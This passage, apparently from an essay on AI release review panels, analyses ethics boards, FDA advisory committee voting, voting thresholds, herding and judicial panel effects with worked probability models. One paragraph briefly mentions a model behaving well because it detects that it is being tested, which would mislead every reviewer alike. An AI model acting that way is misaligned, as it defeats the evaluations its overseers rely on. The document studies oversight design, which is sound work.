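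So the choice of board can decide whether a study goes ahead. Membership may not explain the difference, because the boards also had different habits and ideas of their job. The chair of one participating board did not accept that judging scientific design was part of the board's responsibility. A board that holds this view will approve a badly designed study whoever its members are. The sociologist Laura Stark, who recorded board meetings for her book *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), found that members used their own board's past decisions, or "local precedents", as a guide to new ones. This would keep each board's decisions consistent over time while decisions at different institutions diverged.

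In 1996 a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments reported problems in studies that government agencies had approved and funded. Its reviewers scored 125 studies from 1, for no ethical concerns, to 5, for serious ones, and 14% received a 4 or 5. Two thirds of the studies involved radiation, so the sample was not typical of medical research. Still, some consent forms suggested that patients might benefit from experimental drugs when this was highly unlikely. Lay readers are supposed to be good at catching such claims, but a non-scientist may see that a sentence is confusing without knowing that it is false.

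### Members with industry ties

Some ethics board members have conflicts of interest, as some drug committee members have financial ties. The regulation bars members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest, but compliance depends largely on the members themselves. GAO cites surveys of board members at academic institutions by Campbell and colleagues. In the 2005 survey, 45% of those with conflicts said they did not always disclose them, compared with 20% in the follow-up published in 2015. In the later survey, 32% of members with conflicts did not always leave the room while the board considered the study concerned, and 25% had voted on such a study.

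These figures come from members' own reports of breaking a rule, so the true figures may be higher. They show that members fairly often break a written ban on voting when they have a conflict if nobody checks, but not how those members voted or whether any result changed. Of the 11 boards in GAO's sample, nine required members to disclose possible conflicts on appointment, but only one checked the public register of payments from drug and device companies to physicians.

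Institutions may also have a conflict of interest, because universities and hospitals earn money from the research their boards review. Federal rules do not require boards to manage these conflicts. In GAO's sample, four of the five boards attached to institutions excluded people responsible for bringing in research funding. GAO also lists the practice of requiring an unaffiliated member at every meeting, which the federal quorum rule does not require.

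### Boards that applicants pay

An applicant can avoid a university's board by using a commercial one, which reviews studies for a fee. GAO calls these boards "independent" because they belong to no organisation that conducts or sponsors research. But their income depends on applicants choosing them, so in the sense that matters here they are not independent at all. (GAO's category also takes in non-profit boards.)

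Commercial boards make up about 2% of American research ethics boards, yet they reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the end of this rise by shutting down university research. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the commercial boards' share in 2021, or roughly 44% of all such research.

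Commercial boards are attractive largely because they are fast. Four of them told GAO that they took about a week to begin reviewing an application, compared with three to eight weeks at three boards attached to institutions. Final approval took about three weeks at two commercial boards and 18 weeks at two institutional ones. These samples are tiny, and a faster board is not necessarily more lenient. Commercial boards often meet at least weekly and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs. Some university boards also spend time trying to improve a study's design.

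Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed worried that the pursuit of profit or speed might make boards backed by private equity less attentive to harm, and three said that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study to satisfy a client. Five of the six commercial boards in GAO's sample barred people involved in the company's business operations from serving as reviewers. That protects individual members from sales pressure, but the company still chooses the members and needs the client to come back.

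There is little direct evidence that commercial boards are lenient. In 2009 GAO reported that it had sent three of them an application for a fictitious medical device, and one, which later closed, approved it. The test showed that a commercial board could approve a bad application, but GAO did not send the same application to university boards, and Goldman and Katz had already found that many of those also approved flawed studies.

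Commercial boards look slightly worse in inspections. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA reached its most serious finding in 7% of its inspections of them, compared with 4% of inspections overall. But its letters to boards after inspections mostly concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether the boards approved dangerous studies. GAO found that neither federal agency overseeing the boards had assessed how well they protect participants, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure it. Arnold Ventures, in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, wants Congress to order the development of such measures. It also wants boards to be required to judge whether a trial is scientifically valid, the same duty that the chair disputed with Goldman and Katz.

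Letting applicants choose their board could raise the number of false approvals even if no board is corrupt. Suppose each board approves 10% of the unsafe studies it reviews, and the boards' mistakes are unrelated. An applicant who can try three boards in turn will get an unsafe study approved 27% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. Real boards make some of the same mistakes, so the increase would be smaller. But an applicant who already knows which board is lenient needs only one attempt.

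IFP, a think tank, defends letting researchers choose their review board. It argues that academic researchers must use their own institution's board and have no recourse when it is inefficient, while outside boards meet the same legal requirements and compete on speed and service. Competition will reduce false rejections with little loss of safety if university boards mostly add delay, but it will also remove any scrutiny they add that applicants dislike. Without a measure of how well boards protect people, it is hard to tell whether competition is removing delay or scrutiny.

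The choice of board now matters much more. In the past, each site in a large trial usually used its own institution's board, so a flawed study might pass at some sites and fail at others. Since 2020, federally supported studies involving several institutions have generally had to use a single board. This avoids duplicated work, but a mistake by that board affects every site.

### Outsiders as a source of legitimacy

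Outsiders may be worth including even if they never change a decision. People who bear the risks of research arguably have a claim to be present when others decide about it, and insiders may explain themselves more carefully when an outsider is listening. In a survey by Allison and colleagues, nearly all the scientists and non-scientists agreed that non-scientists have a responsibility to help make research accountable to the public.

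It is less clear whom these members represent. In the same survey, two thirds of the non-scientists and more than three quarters of the scientists thought that non-scientists represented the community's views. After listening to the meetings, Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members offered a non-scientific view of the study more than they represented a community. Klitzman's interviewees often found these members by word of mouth, and many of the members were retired professionals. One board relied on an American Indian representative who turned out to know little about the culture.

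The public may also trust a board more than it should because the board lists an outsider among its members. One chair praised clergy on the board for telling their congregations about the benefits of studies and helping to recruit participants. Klitzman objects that this was never the purpose of the rule and could create a conflict of interest. The clergy were there to review research on behalf of people like their parishioners, but they had become proponents of it.

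## How approval thresholds and committed members change the error rates

The power of one or two people in a release review depends on the approval threshold. On an American research ethics board, for example, the majority can always outvote a lone lay member, but that member could stop any study if approval required unanimity. A small model gives a rough idea of how large this effect is.

### A seven-member panel

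Suppose seven members review a system that is either safe or unsafe. Each judges it correctly with probability 0.7, a number chosen only for illustration, and votes accordingly. Members err independently of one another. Each member therefore votes yes with probability 0.7 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe.

If each of *n* members votes yes with probability *y*, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly *i* yes votes:

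P(*i*) = C(*n*, *i*) × *y*ⁱ × (1 − *y*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of *n*. For an unsafe system, *y* is 0.3, and the probability of exactly four yes votes is 35 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7³, or 0.0972. The same formula gives 0.0250 for five yes votes, 0.0036 for six and 0.0002 for seven. If approval takes at least four yes votes, the probability of a false approval is the sum of these figures, 12.6%. A false rejection is equally likely, because a safe system is rejected when four or more members misjudge it, and each does so with probability 0.3.

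| Yes votes required | False approval | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 35.3% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 67.1% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 91.8% |

Under unanimity, the panel approves only about one in 4,600 unsafe systems, but it also rejects more than nine in ten safe ones, because the probability that all seven members judge a safe system correctly is 0.7⁷, or about 8%. With the same members and the same evidence, raising the threshold reduces approvals of unsafe systems only by increasing rejections of safe ones.

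### Members who always vote the same way

Committed members vote the same way whatever the evidence, with proponents always voting yes and critics always voting no. If approval takes four votes and two of the seven members are committed proponents, approval needs only two votes from the other five. The probability that at least two of those five misjudge an unsafe system is 1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 47.2%.

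| Panel, with 4 of 7 votes required | False approval | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| No committed members | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| One committed proponent | 25.6% | 7.0% |
| Two committed proponents | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| Two committed critics | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| One of each | 16.3% | 16.3% |

A single committed proponent doubles the rate of false approvals, and two nearly quadruple it. If 80 of every 100 applications are safe, the panel without committed members approves about 72 of the 100, and 3.5% of those approved are unsafe. With two committed proponents, it approves about 87, and 11% of those are unsafe. This change would be hard to spot in the panel's record, because an outsider would see only a somewhat higher approval rate, which could equally mean that the applications had improved.

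Pairing a committed proponent with a committed critic removes the bias. Their votes cancel, so the other five members decide by majority, exactly as a five-member panel would. This is much better than having two proponents, but both errors are still somewhat more common than on a panel of seven members who are all willing to change their minds. Raising the threshold works equally well. If a panel with two committed proponents needs five yes votes instead of four, at least three of the other five members must vote yes, and both error rates are 16.3%, the same as with one proponent and one critic.

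Real proponents are rarely this rigid. If the two proponents vote yes on 90% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones, the panel wrongly approves 21% of unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 6% of safe ones. This tilt is much milder because the proponents still respond to the evidence. The model also leaves out everything members contribute besides their votes. A committed critic who finds a flaw the others missed may make all of them more accurate, which could easily be worth more than the lost vote.

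### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

The panel of seven is right 87% of the time, compared with 70% for each member. The French mathematician Condorcet generalised this result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his jury theorem. If members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises as an odd-sized group grows, and it approaches 1. When each member is right 70% of the time, a majority errs 21.6% of the time in a group of three, 12.6% in a group of seven and 2.6% in a group of 21.

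The theorem implies that a company could make its release decisions almost infallible by adding reviewers, but only if their votes are independent. Votes can be related even if members never speak to each other and vote in secret, because the same things influence all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat. If one member is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

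*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) compares a jury's verdict with that of an ideal observer, who interprets the shared evidence perfectly but does not know the truth. This observer will sometimes be wrong because the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding members brings the majority closer to the ideal observer's verdict but does not improve the evidence. The probability of a correct decision therefore rises toward the probability that the evidence is not misleading, but no higher.

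To apply their formula to the panel of seven, suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time and each member interprets it correctly 75% of the time. A member is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, as before. The panel is less accurate than in the original model, even though each member is just as accurate.

| | Independent judgments | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
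| Error rate, majority of 7 | 12.6% | 15.6% |
| Error rate, majority of 21 | 2.6% | 10.5% |
| Error rate, majority of a huge panel | near 0% | near 10% |
| False approvals, unanimity of 7 | 0.02% | 1.3% |

When reviewers' errors are correlated rather than independent, the difference is small for a majority vote of seven, but a unanimity rule produces about 60 times as many false approvals. Seven people rarely make the same mistake by coincidence, but they can easily make it when they have all read the same misleading report. A company that requires unanimity because seven separate errors are so unlikely is assuming that its reviewers err independently, which is probably false.

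Reviewers of AI models are often at risk of making the same mistakes, since most of their evidence comes from the developer. If a model behaves well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, everyone who reads the results will be misled in the same way. Reviewers' shared training has a similar effect. Seven engineers who learned the same methods may all trust the same benchmark, and hiring seven more with the same training would not change that.

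The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, that members err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Members' errors look independent only within a narrow class of cases, in which the evidence and other shared influences are fixed. In some of these classes the evidence is misleading, so each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A panel could have an excellent record on ordinary releases and still do worse than a coin toss when the test results are misleading.

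Members' backgrounds therefore matter even apart from bias. An eighth reviewer who reads the same file in the same way as the first seven adds very little, even if equally competent, whereas one who runs different tests or comes from a field with other methods brings evidence that the first seven lack.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

So far every member has voted according to their own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, concluded that when jurors also consider when their vote would decide the outcome, requiring unanimity to convict can lead to more convictions of innocent people. If a release review requires unanimity to approve, approval corresponds to conviction, and a false approval to convicting an innocent person.

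Suppose approval requires all seven votes, and one member privately judges the system to be unsafe. Her vote can change the outcome only if the other six vote yes, so she should decide as if they will. If the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, and her colleagues vote as they judge, their six favourable judgments against her unfavourable one make the odds about 69 to 1 that it is safe, so she should vote yes despite her own judgment.

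But her colleagues can reason in the same way. If they all ignore their own judgments, their six yes votes are no evidence of safety, and she should go back to voting no. In the Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, members who judge the system safe vote yes, and members who judge it unsafe vote yes just often enough that six yes votes from the others would leave them undecided.

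If members consider the two errors equally bad, those who judge the system unsafe vote yes about 70% of the time. Each member then votes yes on an unsafe system with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.79, so the panel of seven approves about 19% of unsafe systems (0.79⁷). Each member votes yes on a safe system with probability 0.91, so the panel approves 52% of safe systems and rejects 48%. Unanimity now produces more of both errors than a simple majority does.

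Under a simple majority, members have no such reason to vote against their judgment. A member's vote changes the outcome only when the other six split 3–3, and an even split gives that member no reason to doubt their own view. Both error rates therefore stay at 12.6%.

Enlarging the panel does not help under unanimity. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the fact that, under unanimity, this probability does not approach zero as the jury grows. In the example here, false approvals rise from 19% with seven members towards about 23% in a very large panel.

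The size of the effect depends on how members weigh the two errors. Suppose instead that 80% of systems are safe, and that members consider a false approval 20 times as bad as a false rejection. Members who judge a system unsafe then vote yes only about a third of the time. Unanimity produces 1.2% false approvals, far more than the 0.02% in the simple model but far fewer than under majority rule. If members vote strategically under both rules, requiring all seven votes instead of six reduces false approvals only from 1.4% to 1.2%, but raises the share of safe systems rejected from 59% to 79%.

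The argument holds even when votes are not secret or simultaneous. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes that Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold when jurors vote in turn. The argument depends more on the model's assumptions that jurors cannot talk to each other and that a single vote against conviction acquits the defendant.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) takes mistrials into account. In a real trial, a single holdout usually causes a mistrial, after which the prosecution may try again. If both conviction and acquittal require unanimity, a juror's vote can matter when everyone else votes to convict or when everyone else votes to acquit, because dissent in either case causes a mistrial. The juror therefore can't assume that the others favour conviction whenever the vote matters. Coughlan found that honest voting is then an equilibrium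 under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity does well at preventing errors.

Coughlan's version seems closer to most release reviews, where a no vote usually sends the application back for changes or more tests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's original argument fits better when a rejection is final, or when a launch date makes even a short delay nearly as bad as a rejection. In those cases, a reviewer who thinks "everyone else is satisfied, so I must be missing something" is reasoning much as their jurors do.

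### Laboratory tests

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people vote this way. They gave each participant a private clue about which of two states was true, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. They varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity) and whether the group held a non-binding straw poll before the real vote.

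Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own clue pointed to innocence. Because the researchers controlled what each person knew, this is strong evidence that some people reason strategically, or at least behave as if they do. The theory predicted group decisions less well. Unanimity did not produce the extra wrongful convictions that the theory predicts for larger groups. One likely reason is that people vote somewhat erratically, and under unanimity a single stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

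*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compares simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion, in groups whose members wanted the same outcome and in groups whose interests conflicted. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different decisions, roughly as theory predicts. Discussion removed most of the difference and improved decisions under every rule. Participants generally told the truth about their private information.

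If seven members honestly share their judgments before voting, each can base their vote on all seven judgments instead of only their own. If they also weigh the errors in the same way, they will agree on the decision, and it hardly matters whether the rule requires four votes or seven. Much of the threshold's apparent effect may therefore come from members voting without talking first.

Thresholds may still matter in real reviews. As in most laboratory studies, the participants had little at stake. Discussion can do little about a member who will vote no whatever the others say, and a busy panel may stop talking once it has enough votes. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought, although its defenders often argue that it forces people to keep talking.

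### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

A company that fears a false approval much more than a delay should require more than a simple majority, but how many more votes depends on the numbers. With *A* and *R* again standing for the losses from a false approval and a false rejection, and *s* for the share of applications that are safe, the expected loss per application is

(1 − *s*) × (false approval rate) × *A* + *s* × (false rejection rate) × *R*

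If *s* is 0.8, *R* is 1, and a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, the expected loss with a five-vote threshold is 0.2 × 0.029 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.353 × 1, or about 0.40. The table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds and for a false approval 100 times as bad, using the error rates of seven members who vote independently and honestly.

| Yes votes required | Expected loss if *A* = 20 | Expected loss if *A* = 100 |
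|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0.60 | 2.62 |
| 5 of 7 | **0.40** | 0.86 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.55 | **0.61** |
| 7 of 7 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Never approve | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Requiring five yes votes is best when a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, and requiring six is best when it is 100 times as bad. In both cases, requiring unanimity is only slightly better than rejecting everything. Unanimity becomes the best rule when a false approval is roughly 300 times as bad. Above about 1,500 times, the panel should never approve, even with seven yes votes.

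Suppose seven members vote independently and each has a 70% chance of judging a system correctly. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no vote divides them by 7/3. If 80% of applications are safe, the odds start at 4 to 1. A 4–3 vote in favour raises them to about 9 to 1, a 5–2 vote to about 51 to 1 and a 6–1 vote to about 277 to 1. When a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, approval makes sense only if the odds are better than 20 to 1, so the panel needs at least five yes votes. If only half of the applications were safe, the odds would start at 1 to 1 and the panel would need at least six.

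Members who share these priorities have no reason to vote strategically under the five-vote rule. A member's vote changes the outcome only when the other six split 4–2 in favour. Voting as she judges then produces either 5–2, which justifies approval, or 4–3, which does not. Members have a reason to vote strategically when the threshold does not match their own priorities. A company that requires unanimity from reviewers who think five votes are enough may therefore get less protection than it expects.

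Shared evidence limits what any threshold can achieve. Dietrich and List found that sometimes no jury vote can establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, even a unanimous one from ten million jurors. If the evidence reviewers share misleads 10% of the time, unanimity can multiply the odds of safety by at most 0.9/0.1, or 9. Odds that start at 4 to 1 can then rise to at most 36 to 1. Those odds justify approval if a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, but not if it is 100 times as bad. In the second case, the company should reject every application until it has better tests, however many reviewers are in favour.

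Committed members can also make a sensible threshold useless. If two of the seven members are committed critics, a six-vote rule makes approval impossible, and a five-vote rule requires all of the other five to agree, which blocks 83% of safe systems. If the two are committed proponents, the false approval rate under a six-vote rule is 3.1%, compared with 0.4% when there are no committed members. A company can't choose a threshold well without knowing how many of its reviewers have already made up their minds. This is true even without a formal voting rule, since some level of support is still enough to decide the outcome.

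If applicants can reapply a month later, a false rejection may do little harm, which is a good argument for a high threshold. But applicants can also resubmit unsafe systems, and repeated attempts improve the odds of approval, just as trying several ethics boards does for an unsafe study. Under a five-vote rule, an unsafe system's chance of passing rises from 2.9% on one attempt to 8.4% over three, if the panel judges it afresh each time. Delay therefore protects against unsafe releases with little loss mainly when applicants must return with a safer system or better evidence.

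### Vetoes

A veto lets one member stop a release alone. Unanimity gives every member a veto, so one committed critic can block every release. If each of seven members independently has a 5% chance of being such a critic, the panel has a 30% chance of including at least one.

A company can instead give a veto to one person, such as its head of safety. Suppose approval takes four of seven votes, including the veto holder's. If every member, including the veto holder, is right 70% of the time, the panel approves 7.7% of unsafe systems and rejects 34.9% of safe ones. A five-vote rule without a veto rejects about as many safe systems but approves only 2.9% of unsafe ones. Under that rule, it takes three no votes to block a safe system, whereas a veto holder can block one by making a mistake alone.

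The case for a veto therefore depends on its holder judging applications better than the rest of the panel. If the holder is right 90% of the time, false approvals fall to 2.6% and false rejections to 16.3%. When 80% of applications are safe, a false approval is 20 times as bad as a false rejection, and the other members are right 70% of the time, the holder must be right at least 81% of the time for the veto to beat the five-vote rule. A head of safety with access to test results that the others have not seen might be that accurate.

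Who holds the veto matters much more than who the ordinary members are. A holder who always votes no blocks every release. If the holder always votes yes, the veto is never used and the panel becomes one with a committed proponent, which makes false approvals about 26% of the time. Someone could therefore weaken a review by changing who holds the veto, without removing the veto itself.

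## How members influence one another before and during the vote

A panel gains little from having many members if most of them follow the few who speak or vote first. Replacing one member can therefore change how several others vote. The way the vote is held affects how far that influence spreads.

### Herding

Herding means following earlier voters against one's own judgment, and it can be rational. Suppose seven reviewers vote aloud in turn on whether to release a system that is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each is right 70% of the time and considers releasing an unsafe system as bad as blocking a safe one. If the first two vote yes, the odds that the system is safe rise to 49 to 9. A third reviewer who privately judges it unsafe should lower those odds only to 7 to 3, so she votes yes. She would also have voted yes if she had judged it safe, so the fourth reviewer learns nothing from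 her vote. The fourth is therefore in the same position as she was, as is everyone after, and they all vote yes.

A unanimous yes reached by following earlier votes contains only as much evidence as two independent yes votes. If reviewers vote in turn and follow their own judgment whenever the odds are even, an unsafe system receives seven yes votes out of seven 9% of the time, compared with 0.02% if everyone votes at once. Under majority rule, voting in turn raises false approvals from 12.6% to 16.6%. It also makes the panel look far more certain than it should, because 58% of decisions are unanimous instead of 8%.

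Members may also follow others out of deference, or because they dislike standing alone. The panel loses what they knew in those cases too.

### The FDA's change of procedure in 2007

Until mid-2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in the order they sat, often explaining their votes as they cast them. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes a member whom the chair called on first at a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a member voting last who remarked that the count already stood at 5 to 2, so his vote would not change the outcome.

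From August 2007, FDA advisory committee members voted at the same time, at first often by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons. After the vote closes, each member's name and vote go on the public record, and members can explain their choice. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) says the agency made the change because early votes might create momentum, especially in front of a passionate audience, and comments made during the vote might change how later voters understood the question. *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), a later version of Urfalino and Costa's study, calls the new method "secret-public voting".

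The FDA rejected fully secret ballots because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. Urfalino and Costa add an argument from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret ballot protects a voter whom someone else could reward or punish, but a voter who owns shares in the applicant gains from approval even if the ballot is secret. A public record at least lets outsiders notice how shareholders vote. The same reasoning may favor secret ballots for employees who review their own company's AI model, since their managers can reward or punish them.

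Publishing names can also make large committees too cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* models members who care about both the committee's decision and having personally voted for the right option. One vote rarely decides the outcome in a large committee, so members' concern for their own record can outweigh their concern for the decision.

Another fault of voting aloud was that a yes with conditions attached counted the same as a plain yes. Urfalino and Costa consider this more important than the order of the votes. In 2006 a committee voted 8–7, with one abstention, that the data did not show the painkiller Celebrex to be safe for children with arthritis. Four of the seven yes votes applied only to short-term use. Another member asked whether he could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair wanted a plain yes or no, and the member voted no. At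 the 2005 meeting on COX-2 painkillers, members voted 17–15 in favour of marketing Vioxx again. Without the four who attached conditions such as a lower dose, the count would have been 13–15. After the reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes, perhaps because members who would once have said "yes, but" now abstained.

### How much members herded

Three studies found that unanimous votes became rarer once members voted at the same time, as expected if members had been following earlier votes. One of the studies, Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covers 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016.

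| Share of votes that were unanimous | In turn | At once |
|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 45% | 26% |

The three studies overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Urfalino and Costa had only 121 votes, too few to rule out chance. The questions and committees may also have changed after 2007. When Chan and Markou adjusted for such differences, the estimated fall was smaller, at about 12 percentage points (from 44.5% to 32.1%).

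Newham and Midjord estimated how many members herded, which a fall in unanimity alone cannot show, by fitting a mathematical model to 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. In the model, each member privately judges the drug and votes yes if the drug meets their own standard of proof. Some members rely on that judgment alone, and others also consider earlier votes. The researchers estimated how accurate and how strict members were from votes cast at the same time, when nobody could herd. They then used the order of yes and no votes in the older meetings to estimate how many members were following others.

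Researchers estimated that about half of members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of votes cast one after another were herd votes, which the member would otherwise have cast the other way. The share of herd votes is much lower because earlier votes often support what a member already thinks. On a standard committee of 11, 9% is about one vote per question. Even so, in a simulation where the right answer was equally likely to be yes or no, this much herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 9% to 25%.

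Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, were more likely than standing members to heed earlier votes (55% against 38%). An expert invited for one difficult product may therefore add less independent judgment than the organisers hoped. The estimate for patient representatives was the lowest, at 32%, though it is imprecise. This contrasts with the lay members of ethics boards who said that scientists intimidated them. Patient representatives also had less precise information than standing members, so their independence did not make them better judges.

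Members who vote in turn can herd on the right answer as well as the wrong one. Newham and Midjord found that herding on the wrong answer was rare but harmful enough to make simultaneous voting better on average. Simultaneous voting had the largest advantage when members' information was poor, which is when a panel most needs to draw on what every member knows.

### How the voting rule changed the discussion

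Newham and Midjord's model leaves out the hours of discussion before the vote. Chan and Markou argue that the switch to simultaneous voting worked largely by changing that discussion. A member who expects to hear others vote first can wait and learn from their votes, but when everyone votes at once, members who want to learn from one another have to ask beforehand.

The researchers measured the breadth of each discussion with software that places words with similar meanings close together, calculating how widely the words in the transcript were spread. Discussions became broader after the voting rule changed, and broader discussions were less likely to end in unanimity. Broader discussion accounted for about 52% of the fall in unanimous votes, and the remaining effect of the voting rule was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Members also directed more of their questions to one another,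 and speaking time became more equal.

Discussions were broader on FDA committees with a wider range of professions and, less certainly, more consumer representatives. They were also broader where members had larger financial conflicts of interest, perhaps because the FDA lets such people serve only when it needs their expertise. These correlations may not be causal, because the FDA chose members with the product in mind.

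Chan and Markou also tracked the drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. Of those reviewed under the old rule, 6 of 70 (8.6%) later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

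Few studies of any review procedure come this close to measuring false approvals. But every committee changed its rule on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and there had been less time for problems with newer drugs to emerge. After adjustment for time on the market, the fall in boxed warnings was still statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals was not. The 2007 limits on conflicts of interest may also have affected the results. Chan and Markou adjusted for members' conflicts, but the effects of two reforms that began at almost the same time are hard to separate.

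Simultaneous voting also cannot undo the influence members have already had on one another. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on an FDA panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats put them later in the speaking order were more likely to vote in the minority, even at meetings with simultaneous votes. One plausible explanation is that early speakers frame the discussion and persuade others before the late speakers get a turn.

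### Mixed and uniform panels of judges

The FDA's reform changed how members voted, but it doesn't show what happens when the same person sits with different colleagues. US federal appeals courts provide better evidence on that. They usually hear cases in panels of three judges assigned largely at random. Judges' schedules and conflicts of interest keep the assignment from being fully random, but nobody is supposed to match panels to cases. So if a judge votes differently with different colleagues, the colleagues are a likely cause. Researchers usually classify judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

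Richard Revesz's 1997 article *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* examined challenges to environmental rules before the appeals court in Washington. He found that the party of a judge's two colleagues on a panel predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own party did.

In their 2006 book *Are Judges Political?*, Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and colleagues found a similar result in a larger set of more than 6,000 decisions in politically contested areas of law. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes roughly 12 percentage points more often than Republican appointees. The party of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote at least as well as the judge's own party did. In many areas, judges voted most predictably along party lines when all three judges on a panel were appointees of the same party, and least predictably when they sat with two appointees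 of the other party.

A single judge from the other party can make a panel much more likely to follow legal doctrine. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied cases in which judges were supposed to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, focusing on those where doing so went against the panel majority's presumed politics. Panels with one judge from the other party followed the doctrine 62% of the time, compared with 33% for panels drawn from a single party. Cross and Tiller likened the lone judge to a whistleblower, because the judge could expose the majority's departure from the law in a published dissent. Such a judge may change the result without persuading anyone. A lone critic on a release review could do the same only if someone with authority read the critic's objections.

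Sunstein and colleagues found that on abortion and the death penalty, judges voted along party lines whoever sat with them, presumably because their convictions were too strong. Votes may overstate how much judges change their minds, since writing a dissent takes work and a judge who expects to lose may simply vote with the majority. Most of these cases have no agreed right answer, so the studies show that colleagues influence votes, but not that mixed panels decide better. Still, federal judges have jobs for life and do not depend on one another for pay or promotion, so influence could well be stronger among employees of the same company.

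### Group polarisation

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after talking to each other. In a 2005 experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion, so they were not just going along with the group in public.

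Discussion can strengthen the view most members of a group already hold, partly because they produce more arguments for it than against it, and each member hears some that are new. Members may also adjust their position to keep their standing in the group, or become more confident when others agree with them. A release panel of mild proponents could therefore end its meeting strongly in favour of release even if nobody presented new test results.

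Groups are sometimes right to move further in one direction after discussion. If five reviewers have each found a different minor fault in a model, they should all be more worried after sharing their findings. They make a mistake if they count the same evidence several times because several people repeat it. Polarisation also requires an initial lean, and groups that begin evenly divided often move closer together. In the political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls, where mixed groups have balanced briefing papers and trained moderators, opinions do not consistently become more extreme. The judges' votes on uniform panels resemble polarisation, but nobody recorded how those judges leaned before they talked, and the absence of a potential dissenter could explain the same pattern.

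### The chair and the question

The chair can influence a panel without arguing for either side. At the FDA, some chairs treated the spoken vote as a continuation of the debate. Urfalino and Costa quote one who told members in 2006 that they could change their votes after hearing everyone's reasons, and that doing so was "not necessarily a sign of weakness". At the 2005 painkiller meeting, a member objected to the number of abstentions on the drug Bextra. When the committee voted again, ten members changed their votes and the majority for keeping it on the market shrank.

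The FDA guidance tells chairs to seek the views of all members before the vote, including those who cannot vote, and to stop discussion of the question during the vote. It also says questions should not be leading or contain double negatives. A chair who wants to add a question must first check with FDA officials.

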